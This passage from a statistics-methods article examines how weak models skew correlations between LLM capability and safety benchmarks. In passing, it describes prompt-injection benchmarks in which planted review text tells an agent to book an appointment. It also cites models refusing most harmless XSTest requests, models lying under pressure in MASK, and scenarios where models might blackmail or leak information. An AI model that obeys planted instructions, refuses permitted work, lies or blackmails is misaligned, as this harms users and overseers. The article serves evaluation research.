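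The problem extends beyond AgentHarm. *AgentDojo* (2024) tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, and reports that less useful models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when they try. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that an agent called DrugAgent gave successful harmful answers to 1.3% of requests but explicitly refused only 8.7%. A low rate of harm therefore does not imply a high rate of refusal, although the keyword-based count may have missed some refusals.

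### Outputs that cannot be scored

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang et al., 2024) also plants instructions in material that an agent retrieves. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a doctor, and one of the reviews tells the agent to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent books it. Some output fits neither success nor failure, for example because the agent breaks the required format or repeats the user's original request to the tool. The paper calls this output invalid and mainly reports the attack success rate among valid outputs.

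A weak model's attack success rate can depend heavily on whether it is calculated over valid outputs or all cases. Only 1.7% of Llama2-13B's outputs were valid, or about 18 of the 1,054 cases. Attacks succeeded in half of those but in only 0.9% of all cases, so the model looks either highly vulnerable or almost immune. Zhan and colleagues excluded agents with a valid rate of 50% or less from their main table.

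They attribute invalid outputs to a lack of capability, since models rated higher in a public contest where users vote on answers generally produce a larger share of valid outputs. Lack of capability cannot fully explain Llama2-13B's invalid outputs. All of its outputs were valid when the retrieved text contained no attack, so it could follow the format, and the planted instructions must have disrupted it. Whether an agent disrupted in this way has resisted the attack depends partly on how resistance is defined.

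Wang and colleagues reran the benchmark on 300 cases and found valid rates from 38.7% to 100% across 22 models, with higher rates among more capable ones. They scored each model under three treatments of invalid output. Robustness here is the percentage of attacks that fail:

| Model | Valid outputs | Robustness, valid only | Robustness, invalid counted as attack success | Robustness, invalid counted as safe |
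|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 of 300 | 31.9 | 12.3 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 297 of 300 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| o3-mini | 300 of 300 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 87.3 |

Counting invalid output as safe puts Llama-3.1-8B ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash and lowers the correlation with capability. Counting it as an attack success raises the correlation. Leaving it out can move the correlation either way, and it means that models are scored on different sets of cases. An agent may have given valid output mainly on the cases where it was easiest to fool, or hardest. In Wang and colleagues' comparisons with other measures, the choice changed the size of the correlations but none of their conclusions.

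### Always giving the same answer

R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in others. Yuan, He and colleagues (2024), in *R-Judge*, show it records of agents at work and ask it to label each record "safe" or "unsafe". They rank models by F1, which combines two rates. *Precision* is the share of records labelled unsafe that really are unsafe, and *recall* is the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

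F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is π, the share of records that are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the model's F1 is 1.054/1.527 = 0.690.

Wang and colleagues found that labeling every record unsafe, which gives an F1 of 0.690, would beat five of the 21 models with usable results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Yuan and colleagues had instead compared their models with a coin flip, which has the same precision of 0.527 but a recall of 0.5, giving an F1 of 0.513. Four of their 11 models beat the coin flip, but only GPT-4o beat 0.690.

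F1 gives no direct credit for recognising safe records, unlike *specificity*, which is the share of safe records that a model labels safe. In Wang and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest specificity of the 18 models, at 0.04, so it labelled nearly everything unsafe. That score and its other published figures imply an F1 of about 0.70, almost the same as the 0.702 of o3-mini, which had the highest specificity, at 0.97.

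A weak model that usually answers "safe" gets a very low F1. On the records involving planted instructions, Llama-2-7b caught 91.5% of the unsafe cases but cleared only 7.5% of the safe ones, while Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 caught 15.5% and cleared 91.1%. The average of the two rates, called *balanced accuracy*, is 50% for a coin flip or for any model that always gives the same answer. It is 49.5% for Llama-2-7b and 53.3% for the Mistral model, so both are close to chance, yet their F1 scores are 63.0% and 24.8%. Weak models that default to "unsafe" therefore lower the correlation between F1 and capability, and those that default to "safe" raise it. Specificity, the share of safe cases cleared, has the opposite bias because a model that always answers "safe" gets a perfect score.

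Llama-3.1-8B comes first on AgentHarm safety and last on R-Judge specificity, and it has the second-lowest GPQA score of the 18 models. Its effect on the correlation between capability and safety therefore depends on the safety benchmark. Suppose that 17 models show no rank correlation between capability and safety, and an analyst adds one model that ranks last on capability. The correlation becomes −0.16 if the added model ranks first on safety and +0.16 if it ranks last.

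### Ignorance that looks like honesty

A model can also seem honest because it knows too little to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, ask a model neutrally about a fact to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something false. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. The benchmark measures *accuracy*, whether the belief is true, separately from honesty. Across 27 models, the rank correlation with the computing power used in training was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty.

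The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief both count as honest. A model that knew nothing would score 100%. Some of the negative correlation could therefore come from ignorance among the smaller models. The benchmark records these cases separately, so an analyst could check this.

Comparisons between small models are consistent with this but prove little. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B was 64% accurate and 56% honest, while Qwen-2.5-7B was 50% accurate and 60% honest. The difference in honesty is small, and the two models come from different developers.

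The questions in TruthfulQA, an older benchmark, invite answers based on popular misconceptions. Scores at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated more misconceptions, then rose again among still larger models. The correlation between score and model size would therefore be negative in a population of small models and positive in a population of large ones.

### Reporting inability separately

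The most direct remedy for agent benchmarks is to include a harmless version of each harmful task. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that takes no action gets a perfect safety score. Its failure on the harmless version shows that the score came from inaction. In AgentHarm, 14 of the 15 models did about as well on the harmful tasks they accepted as on the harmless ones, with a ratio between the two scores of 0.86 to 1.11. This suggests that the refusal rate contains most of the information about willingness, although the tasks a model accepts may be milder than those it refuses.

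*SafeArena* (2025), a test of web agents, likewise reports refusals separately from completed harmful tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 58% of direct harmful requests, which helps explain its low completion rate. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, and distinguishes agents that stopped from agents that never finished. Each of the five proprietary configurations took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of cases, but only GPT-6.1-sol at low effort was also useful, completing 83.6% of the harmless versions.

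*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives capability failure its own category when grading coding agents. It also shows that a good safety score can mislead for a different reason among strong models, which may refuse harmless requests too. Claude Opus 4.6 had a harm rate of 0% on AgentHarm but complied with only 32.2% of harmless requests on XSTest, a benchmark of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

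On multiple-choice tests, testers can flag every model that scores within two standard errors of chance. On GPQA-Diamond, the cutoff is about 31%, so they would flag both Mistral-Nemo and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the likely effect of weak models under each scoring rule, with all safety scores arranged so that higher means safer.

| Score | Result for a weak model | Effect on the correlation with capability | What to report alongside it |
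|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Near chance on every hard test | Up | Chance level, with models near it marked |
| AgentHarm safety | High if it fails at the tasks | Down | Refusals, failed attempts and scores on harmless versions |
| InjecAgent, valid outputs only | Depends on a small set of cases | Either | Number of valid outputs |
| InjecAgent, invalid counted as safe | High | Down | Results under the other two rules |
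| InjecAgent, invalid counted as attack success | Low | Up | Results under the other two rules |
| R-Judge F1 | 0.69 if always "unsafe", 0 if always "safe" | Down if "unsafe", up if "safe" | Recall, specificity and balanced accuracy |
| MASK honesty | High if it has few consistent beliefs | Down | Lies, honest answers, evasions and missing beliefs |

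## How to test whether weak models drive a result

Weak models can raise or lower a correlation, depending on how a benchmark scores failure. The usual way to test for their effect is *subsetting*, which means recomputing the correlation on only some of the models, such as the large or recent ones. Narrowing the range of models lowers most correlations by itself, so the analyst has to work out how large a drop to expect before interpreting the actual one.

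### The procedure

1. Choose a variable that separates weak models from strong ones, such as model size.
2. Fix the cut-off before looking at any correlation within the subset.
3. Compute the correlation, slope, residual spread and standard deviation of capability, first for the whole population and then for the subset.
4. Predict the subset's correlation from the range-restriction formula (Case 2 if the cut is on capability itself, the three-variable version if it is on something else).
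5. Compare the prediction with the actual correlation, and check whether the slope or the residual spread has changed.

Suppose that 26 models have capability scores with a standard deviation of 10, and that their safety scores follow a line with a slope of 0.8 and a residual standard deviation of 6. The correlation between the two scores is then 0.80. The capability scores of the 13 most capable models have a standard deviation of only 4.7, so under Case 2, the correlation among them should be about 0.53. The table shows four results the analyst might get.

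| Correlation among the 13 | Slope | Residual spread | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.8 | 6 | The narrower range explains the whole fall |
| 0.23 | 0.3 | 6 | Safety rises less with capability among strong models, so weak models inflated the original figure |
| 0.43 | 0.8 | 8 | The slope holds, but strong models scatter more widely around the line |
| 0.78 | 0.8 | 3 | Weak models supplied most of the scatter, perhaps because they were near the floor |

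The scores must stay in their original units, because re-standardising them within the subset makes the slope equal to the correlation, and the comparison then adds no information. The capabilities score should also keep the weights from the full population, since new weights would change the measure as well as the set of models. Case 2 applies to Pearson correlations, so a researcher who has published a rank correlation also needs the Pearson correlation.

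With 26 models, an analyst could plausibly choose any of a dozen cut-offs on each of several variables. Correlations in small subsets vary so much that some cut-off will support almost any conclusion, so the analyst should choose one before seeing the data. An analyst who has already seen the data can report the correlation at every cut-off, next to the value the formula predicts for it.

### Which variable to cut on

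A model's average on the benchmarks under study is a poor basis for excluding weak models, even though every model in the table has one, because selecting on it lowers the correlation between the benchmarks. Among models with exactly the same average on two benchmarks, a model that is better on one must be worse on the other, so the correlation is −1. The effect is similar but weaker among models whose averages fall in a narrow band.

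Take two scores, each with a variance of 1, that correlate at r. Their sum has a variance of 2(1 + r) and their difference a variance of 2(1 − r). If the scores follow a bell curve, the sum and the difference are independent, so selecting models on the sum leaves the spread of the difference unchanged. Suppose the cut keeps a fraction k of the variance of the sum. The covariance of the two scores is a quarter of the sum's variance minus the difference's variance, and the variance of each score is a quarter of the two added together. The correlation in the subset is therefore

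r′ = [k(1 + r) − (1 − r)] / [k(1 + r) + (1 − r)]

The table compares this cut with two others for benchmarks that correlate at 0.80 with each other and with the outside benchmark.

| Variance kept in the cutting variable | Cut on the sum | Cut on one of the two | Cut on an outside benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 10% | −0.05 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

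If scores are normally distributed, the top quarter of models has about 24% of the variance of the full set, and the middle two-fifths has about 9%. An analyst who selected that middle group by average score would therefore find a slight negative correlation between two benchmarks that are strongly correlated across all models.

Averaging more benchmarks weakens this effect. Suppose twelve benchmarks all correlate at 0.80, and the models with the lowest averages are removed until the variance of the average falls to 25% of its original value. Any two of the benchmarks then correlate at 0.48, compared with 0.52 if the average omits those two. A capabilities correlation avoids the problem because the safety benchmark is not part of the capabilities score. The choice of variable also matters little when the weak models are far behind all the others, since cutting on any sensible variable removes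 the same models.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, does not depend on luck in any benchmark, but many developers keep it secret. Parameter count is also unaffected by such luck and is public for open models, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* could not list a size for ten of its 53 models. The same parameter count also indicates different levels of ability at different dates, since a model with 4 billion parameters from 2025 can outscore one with 70 billion from 2023.

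One way to check whether older, weaker models drive a result is to split the models by release date, which is nearly always public. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* repeated its analysis separately on the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released since. Eight of its nine main results held in both halves, including the finding that capability benchmarks with the same label agree more than safety benchmarks with the same label. The gap between the two average correlations was 0.21 among the older models and 0.38 among the newer ones. The ninth result was in the same direction in both halves, but with half the models its interval included zero.

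This is good evidence that old models do not explain the findings. It is weaker evidence that weak models do not, because the newer half still includes small models such as Falcon3 1B, which has a billion parameters.

Scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis are usually the best way to identify weak models, if one is available, because they measure weakness most directly. The benchmark should be easy enough for the weak models to score above its floor. Measurement error will put some models on the wrong side of the cut-off, so the analysis is worth repeating with a cut-off based on model size or compute to see whether the conclusion changes.

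### What a small subset can settle

Fisher's approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for a correlation. The analyst converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts the results back to correlations. A correlation of 0.80 across 26 models has an interval of about 0.60 to 0.91. For 0.53 across 13 models, the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.84, so the subset is compatible with no correlation or with one as strong as in the full population.

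The slope is uncertain too. In the example above, its standard error is 0.12 across all 26 models and 0.38 across the top 13. If the true correlation among strong models were 0.20 instead of the predicted 0.53, an analyst would need about 55 strong models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more after allowing for uncertainty in the prediction.

A *paired bootstrap* is a better test than checking whether the two intervals overlap, because it accounts for the 13 strong models also being among the 26. Luck that raises one correlation therefore tends to raise the other. The analyst draws 26 models at random from the 26, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then computes the correlation across the whole draw and across only the models in it that pass the cut, and records the difference. After several thousand draws, the middle 95%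 of the differences forms an interval for the change.

That interval still reflects the drop caused by range restriction. To test for any difference beyond that, the analyst can recalculate the predicted correlation in each draw and record the difference between it and the actual subset correlation. With only 13 models in the subset, the resulting interval will be rough and often too narrow.

Wang and colleagues used a nested bootstrap to compare a correlation before and after they added models. Across their original 21 models, a combined MMLU and GPQA score correlated at −0.44 with safety in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information. After they added 19 models, the correlation across all 40 was −0.16. The interval for the change ran from −0.25 to +0.78, so the difference may be due to chance.

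Before collecting the last batch of models, they predicted in writing that the new correlation would be between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The estimate fell within the predicted range, but its interval of −0.54 to +0.22 included −0.44. They report both outcomes. Without the prediction, they could easily have presented the weaker correlation as a finding.

Random subsets are a useful addition to the bootstrap. Drawing many random sets of 13 models from the 26 and computing the correlation in each shows how much it can change just because the sample is small, as happened with the seven-model trade-off that Wang and colleagues first saw.

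### Models from the same developer

These calculations treat every model as an independent observation. But models in one series share training data and methods, so a second Qwen model adds less information than the first model from a new developer. Suppose two benchmarks are unrelated, models come in families of four, and scores within a family correlate at 0.7 on each benchmark. The sampling variance of the correlation is then 1 + 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 2.5 times what the usual formula gives, so 26 models provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

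A *cluster bootstrap* deals with this by drawing whole families of models instead of single models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* computes its intervals this way, using 53 models from 31 families.

A simpler check is to leave out one developer's models at a time. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.71 between MMLU and balanced accuracy on R-Judge, and it stayed between +0.66 and +0.82 whichever of nine developers they removed. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was much less stable, at +0.02 across all 18 models but anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which of eight developers they removed.

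Removing one developer's models at a time shows whether a result depends on a single developer. It can miss the effect of weak models that come from several developers, because each deletion leaves most of them in place. If one developer supplied most of the weak models, removing that developer also narrows the range of scores, so the analyst still has to compare the drop in correlation with the drop that the range-restriction formula predicts.

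A *within-family correlation* uses only models from one developer or one series. On their enlarged population, Wang and colleagues computed rank correlations between the same capability score and two safety measures, for each developer with at least four models:

| Developer (number of models) | Capability and resisting jailbreaks | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (8) | +0.64 | +0.59 |
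| Qwen (5) | +0.80 | −0.90 |
| Anthropic (5) | +0.67 | +0.71 |
| Mistral (4) | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| Google (4) | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Meta (4) | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | +0.26 | −0.14 |

More capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI tended to be safer on both measures, while more capable models from Meta, Google and Mistral tended to be less safe. Safety may depend on what each developer does with a more capable model, but the groups are tiny. Four models have only 24 possible orderings, so a perfect correlation, positive or negative, occurs by chance one time in twelve.

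Calculating correlations within a model family controls for much of what differs between developers, but it does not remove weak models. A family that runs from half a billion to 110 billion parameters includes weak models, and scores on nearly every capability benchmark will rise with size. An analyst can address both problems by first removing the weak models, then subtracting each developer's average from its remaining scores and fitting a single line through the results.

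### Controlling for size

A *partial correlation* keeps all the models and estimates how two scores go together among models of equal size. If x and y are the scores and s is the logarithm of model size, the formula is

r(xy given s) = [r(xy) − r(xs) × r(ys)] / √{[1 − r(xs)²] × [1 − r(ys)²]}

If two benchmarks correlate at 0.80 with each other and each correlates at 0.70 with model size, their partial correlation controlling for size is 0.31/0.51, or 0.61. If each instead correlates at 0.90 with size, the partial correlation is −0.05. When the relationships are linear, the partial correlation equals the correlation among models of a single size in the population.

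Sample size can change the sign of a correlation. The correlation between a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark was −0.64 in a selected group of 188 models but about +0.50 across 4,576 models, and Sha and Zhao attribute the difference to sample size.

If a partial correlation stays high, differences in size do not explain the whole relationship. Differences in capability still might, because they can be large even among models of the same size.

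A low partial correlation is harder to interpret. Larger models are more capable partly because they are larger, so controlling for size removes much of the difference in capability that a safety benchmark may be measuring. A safety benchmark that measured only capability could therefore have a partial correlation near zero with a capability benchmark. Weak models also still affect the calculation because they influence the lines relating each score to size, which bend near the floor.

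Wang and colleagues controlled for capability directly. They ranked the models on each measure, fitted a line to predict each safety rank from the capability rank, and correlated the residuals. After this adjustment, AgentHarm safety and resistance to jailbreaks correlated at +0.72 across 19 models, with an interval of +0.17 to +0.97 from resampling developers. The adjustment is only partial because their capability measure covers knowledge but not skill with tools.

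Two other models had no usable AgentHarm result. Across every possible pair of safety scores for them, the adjusted correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78, but the interval would have included zero if both had scored 0.90. Models that fail to complete a benchmark drop out of an analysis even when nobody sets a cut-off. These are often weak models, so an analyst should compare the set of models before and after such losses as carefully as they would for a deliberate cut.

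### What BenchBench varied

Researchers often validate a new benchmark by showing that it ranks models much as an established one does. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, 2024) examined how much such results depend on the models used, drawing on more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models. They measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient, which was roughly 0.2 lower than Pearson's on the same data, so a threshold such as 0.7 is stricter for Kendall's. They also released BenchBench, a software package for running these comparisons.

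One experiment used sets of 5 to 20 models, chosen either at random or as neighbours in the ranking (the third to the seventh, for example). Benchmarks agreed less about neighbours than about random sets of the same size, and the difference grew as the sets became smaller, as expected from range restriction. With few models, the standard deviation of agreement across random sets approached 0.25. Agreement between Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, and MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models.

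Perlitz and colleagues also compared agreement at different levels of the ranking. It was just under 0.5 among the bottom models, below 0.2 in the middle and around 0.3 at the top. If most of the bottom models had been guessing, agreement should have been lowest there. They note that scores varied far more among the bottom models, which may account for the higher agreement, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions about excluding older models.

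One recommendation is to use at least ten models, drawn at random from the whole range of ability, and to report agreement separately for sets of closely ranked models, using several set sizes. Better selection of models reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.20. Combining several established benchmarks into one reference, and judging each benchmark's agreement relative to that of other benchmarks, reduced it further to 0.10.

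These reductions show that the results became more consistent, but consistent results can still mislead, because random draws from a leaderboard full of weak models will give a high correlation every time. Reporting results for neighbouring models separately shows how much of the agreement depends on the wide range of models. An analyst would still need slopes and residual spreads to tell whether the relationship differs among strong models.

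Ten models is also a low minimum. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) follows the advice with fifteen models, chosen to include both similar pairs and very different ones, such as Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-5.6-Sol. It reports that a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true value is near zero, so a coefficient of 0.5 would be within two standard errors of zero. With ten models, the standard error would be about 0.33.

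### The same dispute in image classification

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image classification models and found that those that do better on images similar to their training data usually also do better on images from a different source. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, accuracy on the original test images explained 99.7% of the variance in accuracy on a newer version of the test.

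The models tested included very weak ones, such as simple nearest-neighbour methods and networks trained on 1% of the data. These followed the same line as the strong models, so they were legitimate evidence about the relationship.

The lines were straighter because Miller and colleagues plotted accuracy on a *probit* scale, which stretches the ends of the percentage range. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 60%. The same transformation would help when comparing the slopes for weak and strong language models, since the trend in raw percentages flattens as scores approach 100%.

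A follow-up paper, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), compared the slope of such a line with the slope for how often two models give the same answer. It calculated an interval for the difference between the slopes from 1,000 random subsets of ten models. This method would also suit comparisons between benchmarks.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, a benchmark for detecting tumours in tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy on slides from hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital.

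Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained the last layer of ten trained networks on Camelyon17. They used ten random starting points for each network and trained for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy on the hospitals in the training data had lower accuracy on a new hospital. When they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the negative relationship disappeared and the points formed a vertical band, as an earlier study had reported. They also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

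Teney and colleagues conclude that earlier studies missed these trade-offs because of how they selected models. They made the trade-off on Camelyon17 clearer by adding models trained with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. Some of these added models are less accurate on familiar data than any conventionally trained model, so they show that a trade-off is possible, but not how often developers would encounter one. The conventionally trained models show a negative trend on their own, although only over a narrow range of accuracy.

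## Whether the general factor survives a change of models

The usual evidence for a general factor is that the first component explains a large share of the variation in benchmark scores. This share depends on which models are included, because the correlations between benchmarks do. Published shares for AI models range from about half to more than 90%, partly because researchers used different models and different numbers of benchmarks.

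### From average correlation to first-component share

Suppose that m benchmarks all correlate with each other at r. Each rescaled column has a variance of 1, so the total variance is m. Since no benchmark stands out, the first principal component weights them equally, and its variance works out at 1 + (m − 1)r. Dividing by the total gives

first-component share = [1 + (m − 1)r] / m

With twelve benchmarks, an average correlation of 0.675 gives the first component a share of 70%, and 0.45 gives 50%. When the correlations differ from pair to pair, the formula applied to their average gives the lowest possible share, because the first component's weights explain at least as much variance as equal weights would. Solving the formula for the correlation therefore gives the highest average correlation consistent with a published share, which makes tables with different numbers of benchmarks comparable.

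The general factor's share of the variance can fall from 70% to 50% even if every benchmark depends on the factor exactly as before. Suppose that each score is the sum of a general trait and a part specific to the benchmark, and that the trait supplies 67.5% of each score's variance. If the trait's standard deviation shrinks to 63% of its original value, the average correlation between benchmarks drops to 0.45. Removing the weakest 45% of models from a normally distributed population would have roughly this effect.

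Some researchers use factor analysis instead of principal components. Factor analysis is meant to explain only the variance that the benchmarks have in common, so if every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, the general factor's share of the total variance is r. For ten benchmarks that correlate at 0.75, this is 2.5 percentage points lower than the first component's share.

### Shares from different populations

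Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance. They interpreted these as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The three factors may correlate with each other, so the result does not rule out a general factor. The boundaries between the factors are also uncertain, because with only 29 models each correlation has a standard error of up to 0.19.

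Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, reported a single factor with 85% of the variance across 1,232 models. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, reported 66% across 591 models. Removing weak models could produce a drop of this size. If both figures are the factor's share of variance, and the 591 models had been the strongest 48% of the 1,232, range restriction alone would have reduced the share from 85% to about 67%. But the two studies also used different tests, and the later study's twelve tests covered four broad abilities, which would tend to lower the share in any population. Separating the two explanations would require running the same tests on both populations.

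*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The benchmarks' *loadings*, their correlations with the factor, ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond. Under a one-factor model, the expected correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, which averages 0.75 here.

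| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 0.63 to 0.66, depending on method |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | 75.6% | At most 0.71 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | About 0.75 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% | At most 0.78 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | At most 0.88 |

All five populations have a strong first factor. None of these headline figures shows how much of it would remain among strong models alone.

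Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten recent models a set of tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' overall scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on eleven standard benchmarks, but their scores on one component, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09 with those averages. A general factor found on existing benchmarks may therefore not extend to an unfamiliar kind of test. With only ten models, however, the true correlation for the puzzles could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

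### Model size and near-copies

Most of the large populations come from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested freely downloadable models. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 of its entries. It compared six possible structures by *confirmatory factor analysis*, in which the analyst specifies the factors in advance and checks how well they reproduce the observed correlations.

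Reporting six separate benchmark scores amounts to assuming six unrelated abilities. This structure fitted the correlations worst, with an error of 0.09 on a standard index, against 0.06 for a single general factor. The preferred structure had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, and its error was 0.05. Every structure tested still underestimated the links between questions from different benchmarks. On this evidence, the usual way of reporting scores makes benchmarks look more independent than they are.

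Some of those correlations may come from the set of models tested. Hardy and colleagues point out that many are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Near-copies tend to answer questions the same way on every benchmark.

The general factor closely follows model size. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 1.05 units on the general factor, and this slope changed very little when the analysis added controls. The factor specific to MMLU-Pro rose by 0.52, while the other benchmark-specific factors changed by 0.13 or less in either direction. In Kearns's statistical model of leaderboard results, size predicts several abilities, and those abilities predict the scores. This removes the dominant factor and fits better than ordinary factor analysis on indices that penalise complexity.

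Model size cannot explain all of the correlation between benchmarks. Sha and Zhao controlled for size across the 3,502 leaderboard models with a known parameter count, and all 15 pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively. The correlation between MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, fell from about 0.50 to 0.32. Models of the same size can differ in the quantity and quality of their training data, so a general factor could persist among them.

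A strong general factor may still not reliably identify the best models. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the entries by the general factor, the new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's. Of the models in the bottom 1%, 64% stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did. Similarly, when Sha and Zhao gave the six benchmarks random weights, the leading model changed in 38% of trials. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH.

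### The factor from 2019 to 2025

Krakauer collected 39 major models released between 2019 and 2025 and divided them into four periods. This table uses four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming:

| Release period | Models with all four scores | Average correlation | First-component share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
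| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The formula reproduces the first three shares to within a percentage point. For the last period it gives 57%, which is less accurate because the correlations in that period are too uneven for equal weights to be the best choice.

Krakauer links the decline to the arrival of models trained to reason at length before they answer, and suggests that developers had begun to specialise. But the last period has only four models, and with four models the share cannot fall below a third, even if the benchmarks are unrelated. Strong models were also approaching full marks on several tests by then, which left little variation except noise. Krakauer treats most of the results as provisional for lack of data.

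A cumulative version of the analysis hides almost all of the decline since 2023. When Krakauer added models in order of release and recomputed the share each time, it never fell below 90% and finished at 93.3%. The recent models have different patterns of scores, but the older models remain in the table and keep the overall range wide.

Krakauer also subtracted a linear release-date trend from every score. Release date had explained between 47% and 72% of the variance on each of the five benchmarks. After the subtraction, the first component's share of the variance across 19 models fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71. So the improvement of models over time accounts for some of the factor but not most of it. Models released on the same date still differ in size and budget, so this method does not test whether weak models account for the rest.

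Leaving out one model at a time hardly changed the first component's weights on the four-benchmark table. On a five-benchmark table that included GPQA Diamond, the most influential model was DeepSeek V3, which is strong and recent. This check tests only the weights, which can stay the same while the share of variance the component explains rises or falls.

### Subsets of one leaderboard

Sha and Zhao provide the broadest set of subset comparisons. They measure *effective dimensionality*, which estimates how many independent directions of variation a table of scores contains. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the principal components, then

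effective dimensionality = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The effective dimensionality is 1 if one component captures all the variance, and m if all m components are equally large. For the six benchmarks, it is 1.66 across the 4,576 leaderboard models. In seven subpopulations, including the Qwen family, the Llama family and several size classes, it ranged from 1.49 to 2.20. If every pair of benchmarks correlated equally, the ends of that range would correspond to correlations of 0.78 and 0.59, and to first-component shares of about 81% and 66%. The factor is weaker in some subpopulations than in others but large in all of them.

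The correlation of 0.96 between BBH and MMLU-Pro is especially robust. It is 0.97 among Qwen models and 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters. Under the range-restriction formula, the drop to 0.88 would be expected if the large models' scores had 55% of the full population's spread. Weak models raise this correlation a little, but an analyst who looked only at strong models would still call the two benchmarks near-duplicates.

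The correlation between MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, changes from +0.50 to −0.64 (interval −0.71 to −0.54) when the analysis is restricted to a subset of 188 models. The subset consists of the models with public scores on each benchmark's subtasks, and it over-represents well-known models.

Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal mainly to the different mix of model sizes in the two populations, but their own controls count against this. If size caused the reversal, the correlation among models of similar size should have the same sign in both populations. Within the 188 models, it is still −0.63 after adjusting for size. It is −0.68 among the 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, and −0.30 among the 50 larger ones. In the full leaderboard, the correlation is positive in every subpopulation they examined, including the size classes. They accept that selection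 or training style probably also plays a part.

The other correlations in the subset suggest what that part might be. GPQA and MuSR correlate at +0.69, but both correlate negatively with MATH and with IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Hardy and colleagues found the same division in a different analysis, where models set up to follow instructions in a chat format scored higher on the factors specific to IFEval and MATH and lower on those specific to GPQA and MuSR. A subset that mixed such models with others of similar general ability could therefore show negative correlations even if it contained no weak models.

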